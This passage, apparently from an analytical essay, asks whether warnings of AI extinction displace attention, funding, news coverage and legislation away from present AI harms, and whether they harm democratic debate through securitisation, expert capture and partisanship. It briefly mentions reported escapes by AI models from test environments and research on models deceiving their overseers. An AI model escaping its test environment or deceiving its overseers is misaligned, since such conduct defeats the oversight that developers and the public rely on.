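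The first of these explanations is shaky. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that people who think about death defend themselves by clinging to what they already believe. Laboratories in a project called Many Labs 4 repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and could not reproduce the result. The reaction to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also counts against the explanation, since the film frightened many Americans and may have influenced policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the war. That is reasonable, but it would mean that unfamiliarity with the danger matters more than the thought of death.

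The message tests are also campaign research. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public against the risks of AI, and the paper sets out to recommend a strategy, not to settle whether one worry displaces another. A message about extinction could fail to recruit people and still distract them from other harms. Trippenbach and colleagues also published the tests in November 2025, when they could reasonably write that talk of extinction had failed to produce a mass movement. Ten months later, in September 2026, Coxon's posts reached a mass audience, and 77% of those who answered Quinnipiac's poll wanted American companies to slow down the development of powerful AI or stop it until someone could check that it was safe. Warnings of extinction can evidently attract a lot of attention, although the poll can't separate their effect from everything else in the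 news.

Trippenbach and colleagues think the case for existential risk is logically sound, and they say "early warnings of mortal danger" moved them to act. They still recommend playing down extinction and talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, because public anger about these would create demand for laws that also reduce the larger danger. This is close to the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, since everyday harms would draw people into a campaign that began with extinction. A father who joined because of his son's chatbot might get the chatbot rules he wanted, but he could fairly ask which danger the organisers would put first if they had to choose.

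## Does extinction talk change what governments, funders and newsrooms work on?

Extinction talk could push AI's other harms, such as deepfakes and loneliness, off institutions' agendas, even if the people who work there stay worried about all of them. A parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings on technology can't hold an eleventh, a newspaper has only one front page, and a foundation that has spent its budget has to turn down the next applicant.

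*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, 2007) examines about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. It finds that the American government was less likely to send help when a disaster coincided with another big story, such as the Olympic Games. The Games had nothing to do with how much help the victims needed, so the likely explanation is that they displaced news about the disaster, and officials responded to the news. Extinction warnings could displace news about other AI problems in the same way, but they could also lead to more of it, since a reporter who takes up AI because of such a warning may go on to write about chatbots.

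### The distraction argument, step by step

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from editorials, blogs and interviews. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the team was not entirely neutral.

As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, extinction talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, allows companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. A further premise is that if these effects occur, extinction talk distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened,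 whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would get in the way of work on existing harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for this than extinction talk, since it could have attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. The extra money could also pay for work on existing harms.

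The claim about executives looks stronger now than when they wrote. They pointed out that academics and campaigners had also signed the 2023 statement, and that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy had long dominated policy debates, usually by playing the dangers down. But on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms are close to what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. However, Trump had already resisted calls for new AI rules, which explains the lack of regulation at least as well as extinction talk does.

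Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently talk about future risks in order to avoid present ones. They note that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. Neither example is strong evidence, because a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk about the distant future, and it can warn the public about superintelligence while keeping its staff quiet.

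Their best evidence concerns politicians. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. One of his objections was that it did not cover smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. If extinction talk had taken over his agenda, he would probably have done the reverse.

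Swoboda and colleagues respond to the final premise by arguing that attention to one risk doesn't always take attention away from another, but they concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might spend a research budget on cleaning up a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That is a fair assessment of the evidence its supporters have offered, but extinction talk might still displace other work for a simpler reason, unrelated to hype or executives. Officials have limited time, and if they spend a day on escaped models, they can't spend it on election deepfakes.

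### Has the extinction framing locked itself into policy?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *AI going rogue?*, a paper from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy and "creating political lock-in effects". Lock-in happens when an early choice becomes hard to reverse. For example, if a city builds motorways, its people may end up living too far apart for trams to be practical.

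Their examples include Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the 2023 warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament that September. A year later, Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite SB 1047 and the ties between the Trump administration and technology billionaires such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen.

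These examples come from the introduction. The research is a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk, and it found that almost none discussed who owns AI, what infrastructure it needs or how politics might affect it. That is a useful criticism of the papers, but it isn't evidence of how governments spend their time.

Several of the examples also look weaker now. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Andreessen has spent years ridiculing the fear of extinction, so he is an odd person to credit with spreading it. The Trump administration mostly moved in the opposite direction, and at a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

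International texts have moved in the same direction. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and innovation, MeriTalk reported, whereas the declaration from the first summit, in Britain in 2023, focused heavily on safety. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a G20 text dated six days before Coxon resigned, opens with productivity, competitiveness and the revival of factories. This change brought no obvious increase in attention to democracy, so economic growth may be the strongest competitor for governments' attention, and it can displace worries about both extinction and democracy.

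The European code of practice is better evidence of lock-in. Its final version, from July 2025, asks companies with the most capable models to assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies that signed the code have to keep assessing these risks even after press coverage fades. Most of the four are possible catastrophes, though manipulation could include attempts to sway an election.

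During the alarm of 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This is a very explicit case of one concern displacing another, although the government gave national security and crime as its reasons, rather than extinction.

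Yet researchers at the same institute led two of the largest experiments on the harms that extinction talk is supposed to hide: Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 persuasion study and Kirk and colleagues' chatbot trial. The institute might not have existed without the extinction fears of 2023.

### What is missing from the official texts?

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues make a narrower claim than Bareis and colleagues. They argue that a "visibility gap" separates the harms researchers have documented from the risks governments discuss, particularly at Britain's 2023 summit and in the G7's talks on AI. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage.

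The review shows that governments had plenty to discuss. It doesn't measure what they discussed before extinction became a public subject, so it can't show that they dropped any topic. It also suggests that some harms may also be overlooked because researchers seldom study them. Many of the papers concerned bias, but few focused on people becoming too dependent on AI. If officials in 2023 ignored companion chatbots, they may simply have been following the researchers, who had written little about them either.

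According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit was held to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The other covered topics including democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the wider harms. That is reasonable for a biased hiring program, which a national court can deal with, but less so for disinformation, which crosses borders easily.

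The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed, is broader than its critics sometimes suggest. It does not use the word "extinction", and it lists fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content among the issues to address, calling all of them "critically important". But the plan of work at the end is an "agenda for addressing frontier AI risk". Counting mentions of each issue would make the declaration look more balanced than it was, because writing a sentence in a preamble takes a government much less effort than running a programme that needs staff and meetings.

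American policy in 2023 was broader still. President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* came five months after the statement on extinction and addressed bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term because he considered it an obstacle to innovation. It had lasted less than fifteen months, which limits its value as evidence that governments can deal with everything at once.

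The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the companies in September 2026, is narrower. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of controls in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models don't break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved.

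Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they need. An auditor can only confirm that a company meets its own standard, and nothing in the four layers requires that standard to cover elections or lonely teenagers. But the accord isn't only about the distant future, because its clause on hacking followed the summer's escapes from test environments, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reported.

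Three proposals before Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for certain unintended actions by their models, and allow limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by early December, and none would override stronger state laws.

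| Text | Loss of control | Elections | Concentrated power | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, including alignment with human intent | Mentions disinformation, but not elections | No | No |
| California's election deepfake laws, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | No | Slightly, through plans for public computing power | No |
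| California's SB 243, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Yes, including unintended hacking | Not in the four layers of controls | Only through auditors and company boards | Not in the four layers of controls |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, 2026 | Yes, through evaluations and the power to block models | Not the main subject | Indirectly, through a regulator that could overrule a company | Not the main subject |

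Concentrated power gets the least attention. The distraction hypothesis doesn't easily explain this, because the laws on deepfakes and companions, which have nothing to do with extinction, also neglect it. Governments may find it harder to regulate the power of large companies than the particular products those companies sell.

### The laws that passed anyway

American states passed more laws about AI's existing harms after 2023, which suggests that extinction talk did not simply displace other concerns. About five states had laws on deceptive AI content in elections at the start of 2024, and 26 had them by the end of 2025.

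Laws on companion chatbots followed. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companies to tell users that a companion is an AI if they might otherwise take it for a person, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. New York's rules on companions took effect the following month. A reminder every three hours wouldn't interrupt the fifteen-year-old who talks to her companion for two hours a night, but legislators had at least started to consider users like her.

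Two weeks before he signed SB 243, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. The legislature had therefore addressed both kinds of danger in one session. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of AI companions because he feared it would amount to a ban. Congress also passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent.

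Where efforts to deal with existing harms failed, the obstacles were often ordinary. A federal judge struck down two of California's election deepfake laws in August 2025, one because it conflicted with a federal law that protects websites and the other because it violated free speech. For campaigners who want such laws, the First Amendment is probably a bigger obstacle than Coxon. A federal bill against deceptive AI content in elections got through a Senate committee in May 2024, but Congress did not pass it.

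These cases rule out a strong version of the distraction hypothesis, in which legislators who are busy with extinction have no time for anything else, but extinction talk may still have reduced the number of other laws they passed. Perhaps 35 states would have passed election laws if governors and their staff had heard less about superintelligence. The number of laws could have risen despite this effect, because deepfakes were getting cheaper to make and a presidential election was approaching.

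### Who pays for what?

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a late-2023 check of Google searches, policy, funding and the popularity of researchers who work on existing harms, which found little sign that any of these had suffered. In a simple statistical model, more searches for existential risk were associated with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and slightly less interest in AI and copyright. This was weak evidence in either direction, because the model assumed that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

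In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the second one may have been well under way before anyone signed the statement.

Priorities have had time to change since then, and funding has kept growing. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme whose main subjects include democracy.

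Extinction-related work has mostly relied on other donors. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which set aside about $40 million in early 2025 for technical research on AI safety. Comparing this with Humanity AI's roughly $100 million a year would be misleading, because Humanity AI also pays for education and culture, Open Philanthropy made other grants on AI, and AI companies spend unpublished amounts on their own alignment research.

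Where the money would otherwise have gone matters more. Open Philanthropy also pays for malaria prevention and for better treatment of farm animals. If it gives another $10 million to alignment research, it may well have less to spend on mosquito nets, while a group that studies biased software might never have been considered for the money. So extinction talk could take money from causes that have nothing to do with AI without reducing funding for work on AI's existing harms.

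Academic time is harder to track than grants. A graduate student who could study either chatbot dependence or deceptive models will write a thesis on only one, and the choice leaves no record of the topic they passed over.

### What newspapers print

Newspapers are easier to study than funders because what they print is public. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to sort by topic millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed 57 people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main debates: whether AI's abilities come from human design or emerge from scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

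The debate over how fast to develop AI may draw attention away from some harms even when nobody mentions extinction. Someone who wants better rules for companion chatbots has no obvious side to join, because a company could build a manipulative one quickly or slowly.

Anthis and colleagues aimed to map how people make sense of AI and did not test whether attention to one subject reduces attention to another. They describe earlier work by Fabrizio Gilardi and others, who identified four narratives in the news: existential risk, the case for accelerating AI, immediate risks to society, and a balance of risks. They also cite Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who examined thirty years of AI coverage in the New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope for its use in health care. Coverage of two subjects can evidently grow at the same time when total coverage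 is rising.

Whether extinction talk has displaced other AI coverage can depend on how displacement is measured. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in one year, including 20 about elections. The next year it publishes 300, including 120 about extinction and 40 about elections. The share about elections has fallen from 20% to about 13%, which a critic of extinction talk could call displacement, but the number has doubled, which a defender could call amplification. Front-page coverage would be a better test, because the space there is fixed.

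### What a convincing test would need

Most of the evidence compares one year with another, and too much else changed in between to isolate the effect of extinction talk. A better test would take a warning that arrived suddenly on a known date and compare institutions that were heavily exposed to it with similar ones that were not. It would measure something in limited supply, such as hours of hearings, front-page stories or staff posts.

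Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 separates the before and after periods. It came eight weeks before the midterm elections, when newspapers would have written more about AI and politics anyway. The comparison group is meant to account for that increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers that covered Coxon heavily cut their front-page stories about AI and elections from 12 a month to 9, while similar newspapers that barely covered him went from 12 to 15. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the loss at 3 stories a month. The second group's increase suggests that the first group would also have reached 15 without his warning, which puts the loss at 6.

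If the first group had instead gone from 12 to 14, the before-and-after comparison would seem to support defenders of extinction talk, even though the newspapers would still have run one story fewer than they otherwise would have. Readers could make the same mistake with the growing number of state laws and grants.

The calculation works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the warning. Editors who put Coxon on the front page may already have been more interested in AI than in elections. To get round this, researchers could borrow Eisensee and Strömberg's method and look for places where an unrelated event, such as a hurricane or a local scandal, pushed Coxon out of the news that week. For legislatures, they could compare committees that had already set their autumn hearings by 8 September with committees that were still choosing them.

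They would also have to follow both groups for at least a year. A newsroom can change its front page overnight, but a legislature may need months to draft a bill, and a foundation may not reconsider its priorities until the next budget. Much of the work would be counting entries in hearing calendars, grant lists and newspaper archives, which are mostly public.

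## Can the language of extinction damage democratic debate?

Even if talk of extinction takes no headlines or hearings away from other problems, it could still harm democracy by changing how people argue about AI and who gets to decide. Critics fear that it will justify emergency powers, turn company researchers into the main authorities on a public question, work as advertising, and leave people divided or resigned. Polls show a widening political divide over extinction, but not what caused it. The other fears have much less direct evidence and rest largely on analogies with terrorism, nuclear weapons, Covid and climate change.

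### Declaring an emergency

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". His statement had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency, as Gioino explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). A formal declaration would give the president access to more than a hundred special powers that Congress has written into other laws.

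In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term securitisation for the process by which an issue becomes an emergency. Someone with a public voice presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state, a way of life or the human species. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, leaders can break rules that would normally bind them, for example by acting in secret or without a vote. We can't use the theory to judge whether a threat is real, since a government can securitise an imaginary danger or leave a real one to ordinary politics. According to E-International Relations, Buzan, Wæver and their colleagues generally saw security as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics.

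Sanders's speech contains most of these elements. He wants to protect humanity, thinks AI may escape human control, and has to persuade Congress, but he hasn't asked anyone to break a rule.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They distinguished the language of threat, which calls for exceptional measures against a danger to survival, from the language of risk, which calls for precautions and regulation. They classed the 2023 statement on extinction as language of threat, partly because it compared AI with nuclear war. That label seems too strong, since the statement was one sentence long, named no enemy and called for no exceptional measures.

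Threat language was much clearer in texts about national security. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentioned China 696 times. In 2024, another commission that advises Congress made one of the most drastic official proposals. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atom bombs, to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence for the sake of national security rather than human survival.

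Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains how such measures can make everyone less safe. If one country arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't tell whether it plans to attack, so they arm too. Fear of extinction could feed an AI race in the same way if each government decides it can trust only its own AI. Common Dreams reported that Sanders himself has quoted the head of the CIA calling AI models "almost like a doomsday device", which a general might take as a reason to acquire one before other countries do.

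Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, worry about what they call the Stomp Reflex, in which governments respond to disaster by increasing their own control. Their examples include the Patriot Act, which widened American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the secrecy around nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This gives little support to the idea that democracies must give up their usual checks to stay safe. It doesn't prove that the provisions killed people, though, because governments that use more of them may also be worse at organising relief.

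The best-known argument for extreme surveillance comes from Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but someone may one day draw a black one, a technology that would almost certainly destroy civilisation under present forms of government. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To survive, that world would need police who could stop almost anyone before they acted. As an extreme illustration, he describes a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the recordings for trouble and alerts officers.

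Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would use such a bomb. That is about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and since nobody knows who they are, the police would have to watch everyone. If the software wrongly flagged just one innocent person in a thousand, that would be about eight million people.

Bostrom did not recommend building this system now, and he warned that it could help a despot. Cremer and Kemp object that some people would welcome the trade and others would be appalled by it, so researchers shouldn't assume that the risk is acceptable. Whether AI calls for anything similar depends partly on hardware. As long as the most capable AI needs enormous data centres, inspectors can monitor those without watching everyone else. If someone could build dangerous AI on a home computer, a government that feared extinction would have a reason to search homes.

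So far, though, American politicians who fear extinction have mostly tried to pass laws in the usual way. Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned, and by the time of the speech it had been in a Senate committee for months. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) described his political playbook as "centered on human survival", but Sanders drew his comparisons from ordinary consumer protection. According to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), he pointed out that the authorities would investigate a company whose toys injured children and shut a restaurant that made its customers sick. He also listed threats to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional wellbeing.

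Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells agree that many AI rules don't require an emergency. Companies that make drugs or aircraft already have to report their test results, and AI companies could do the same. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a system to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain ability would probably require securitisation first.

Passing a law through the normal procedure isn't a complete safeguard. The Patriot Act was an ordinary law too, and Congress passed it within 45 days of the September 11 attacks, with only one senator voting against it. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, so anyone worried about emergency powers should check what powers it gives the new regulator, whether they expire and whether a court can review them.

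### Who gets to be an expert?

Ball found it odd that a junior researcher had set off the panic of September 2026, and was dismayed that journalists so rarely asked how Coxon and Hubinger knew what they claimed. Most seemed to assume that the people who make AI understand it best. He quoted Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Sanders relied on the same kind of expertise in December. He told the Senate he was "not an expert", urged Congress to listen to people who were, and quoted researchers and chief executives.

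Hubinger has studied for years whether a model will deceive its overseers, which is partly a technical question. How much danger people should accept in return for new medicines is a different kind of question. An engineer can tell a town how likely a bridge is to collapse, but that doesn't entitle the engineer to decide whether to build it.

Cremer and Kemp make a similar complaint about the academics who study existential risk. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian" outlook, which values a future with enormous numbers of happy, technologically enhanced beings. Under Bostrom's early definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably not put such a future in the same category as a nuclear war. The field is also concentrated in a few elite universities and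 the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires fund a disproportionate share of it.

However, Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone would agree on avoiding extinction. They suggest studying extinction separately from the question of which future would be best. Their objection therefore applies less to Coxon, who warned that people might die, than to someone who wants to protect humanity's "potential" and has already decided what that potential is.

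Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) see this agreement as part of the problem. They work for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that preventing extinction looks like a neutral priority because nobody is in favour of extinction. Everyone in a hospital wants patients to live, but they still have to argue about who gets the next bed. Similarly, people who agree that AI must not kill everyone still have to decide who should build it and who should bear the burdens. Loi and colleagues think that debating how to align a superintelligence that everyone treats as inevitable leaves little room for those decisions.

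Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares AI doom with religious prophecy. In both, a fallen world passes through a time of trial and then reaches either destruction or paradise. In the AI version, the saviour is the researcher who solves alignment. The comparison may explain why the story feels familiar and why people give its tellers so much authority, but it's weak evidence about the danger. Thelot's own examples include scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second, a story that fits the pattern just as well even though asteroids do hit the Earth.

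Many of the scientists who warn about extinction do not work for AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Bengio is a university professor. Company insiders can also be valuable witnesses because they see things that outsiders can't. In 1996 Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, said on American television that the company had manipulated the effect of nicotine in its cigarettes. Viewers could believe him without wanting tobacco scientists to be in charge of public health.

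The public doesn't seem to defer to the companies either, even when it takes a warning from the industry seriously. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 31% of Americans said they had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. When Quinnipiac polled Americans after Coxon's warning, most wanted companies to slow down or stop until someone could check that powerful AI was safe.

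Still, Hinton and Bengio are computer scientists, so replacing company researchers with independent ones doesn't answer the whole complaint. A panel on extinction could include Hinton and Bengio, along with people who know how armies, factories and power grids work, since a machine would need those to kill everyone. Citizens would still have to decide which risks are worth taking.

### Warnings as advertising

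Richard Seymour's September 2026 article in Jacobin is titled *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains how the pitch could work. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, so they need investors to believe that they have the most powerful technology in history. An AI capable of wiping out civilisation could presumably do routine office work too. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks a warning can help sell the technology whether or not the speaker intends it to.

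Critics can also help a company sell its products by repeating its boasts as warnings, a mistake Vinsel calls criti-hype. This is a good reason to test a company's claims before fearing them. But the term only fits if the claims are exaggerated, so calling a warning criti-hype can't show that the danger is unreal.

Some evidence suggests that talk of extinction isn't a very good way to advertise AI. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the adverts he describes, AI organises a book club or helps with a eulogy. If fear of death attracted customers, we might expect at least a few companies to use it in their commercials.

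Investors may respond differently. Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), says that AI companies promise investors machines that can do people's jobs, so that employers can fire the workers and share the saved wages with the AI company. This promise depends on AI being very capable, and a warning of extinction might make it sound more capable. But showing that their models can do the work would be a safer way for the companies to persuade cautious investors.

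In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks it absurd for AI companies to talk this way. Ford's announcement would be absurd largely because nobody would buy the truck, so the example works better as a complaint about responsibility than as evidence that such talk is clever marketing.

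Researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply by showing managers or investors the same description of an AI product, adding a warning about extinction to half of the copies, and asking what they would pay. Critics have mostly argued from motive instead. Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the boom in investment.

Warnings could also help large firms by leading to rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Suppose a safety audit costs $5 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice the expense, while a start-up with $3 million in the bank would have to close. Many kinds of regulation have this problem, and legislators often deal with it by exempting small companies or limiting the rules to the largest AI models.

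Chatbot subscribers have accused the companies of a very different motive. According to the Associated Press, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. If rival companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers may pay the same price for a less capable product. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

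The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court ruled that it isn't enough to point out that competitors behaved alike. The subscribers' theory also fits badly with the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch, since it treats them as part of a plan to give customers less. But they have a point about who decides how fast AI should advance. If four companies privately agreed on the pace, the public would have no more say than it has when companies race. A law would bind every company, and voters could elect people to change it.

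We can't judge from these motives whether the warnings are true. Some of the people who warn also have little to gain, such as Coxon, who gave up shares when he left, or Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build superintelligence. But a researcher who resigns shows only that he was sincere, and his former employer may still use his warning to impress investors. Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient risk for companies, because if AI stays under control they keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. That argument leaves out the possibility that governments believe the warning and ban the product.

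### The new Covid?

Lind, an American political writer, responded to the September alarm with *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). He argues that rushed regulation is bad, and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers. He would rather regulate AI's uses in medicine, commerce or defence than treat it as one technology. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, a combative regulator of big companies under President Biden, had both just said that existing laws could be used against dangerous AI.

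The comparison with Covid supports part of his argument. Governments used emergency powers more in 2020 than ever before, according to Cremer and Kemp, and many people came to think that some restrictions, such as long school closures, had done more harm than good. But the virus killed millions of people, so people were right to warn about it early. Existing laws are also of limited use against extinction, because a court can't punish a company for a harmful product if everyone is dead.

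A better reason to think about Covid is that it became a party issue. Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) among registered voters in Florida and Ohio. Once vaccines were available to all adults, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Differences in vaccination may well explain much of this gap. If people judge a safety measure by which party supports it, some may turn down one that would have protected them.

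The same thing could happen with AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, warned that politicising extinction could make the debate about it worse. Since 2023, liberals in YouGov's polls have become much more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives have hardly changed. The language of extinction may not have caused this divide, since both groups heard the warnings. Trump's friendliness towards the AI industry could have made liberals more suspicious of it and conservatives less so.

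The divide is also recent, so it may not last. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complained that the left had largely refused to engage seriously with AI, leaving the debate to the right. Sanders has since made human survival central to his politics. Jacobin has published several attacks on AI doom, but its *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) accepts that AI poses major threats and proposes to address them by challenging the industry's concentrated power. A conservative who agrees about the danger might hesitate to join a campaign against what Sanders calls "AI oligarchs". In that case the division would come from the politics attached to extinction, and a Republican who warned about it in different terms might have more success with conservatives.

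### Does doom make people give up?

If people think a catastrophe is inevitable, they have no reason to vote, protest or join a campaign. The writer JA Westenberg, quoted by Avdi, calls doomerism "a form of political paralysis". In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), Doctorow insists that the dominance of AI is not inevitable. Richards and colleagues had worried in Noema that using an issue as emotive as extinction to draw attention to AI safety "may backfire".

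Research on frightening messages in general gives only limited support to the fear that talk of extinction damages democratic debate. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering more than 27,000 people. They found that such messages usually moved attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and found no conditions under which they backfired. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger. But many of these studies concerned health, where people can reduce a risk such as lung cancer by changing their own habits, and nobody can make a superintelligence safe that way.

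Climate change is a closer comparison because it also needs collective action. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Upsetting information about the consequences was the most effective at getting people to share a climate message on social media. But none of the eleven increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. An alarming post about AI could likewise reach millions of people without persuading many of them to attend a meeting. Consistent with this, extinction was the weakest theme for recruiting people in Trippenbach and colleagues' tests, though a message that fails to recruit someone hasn't necessarily made them give up.

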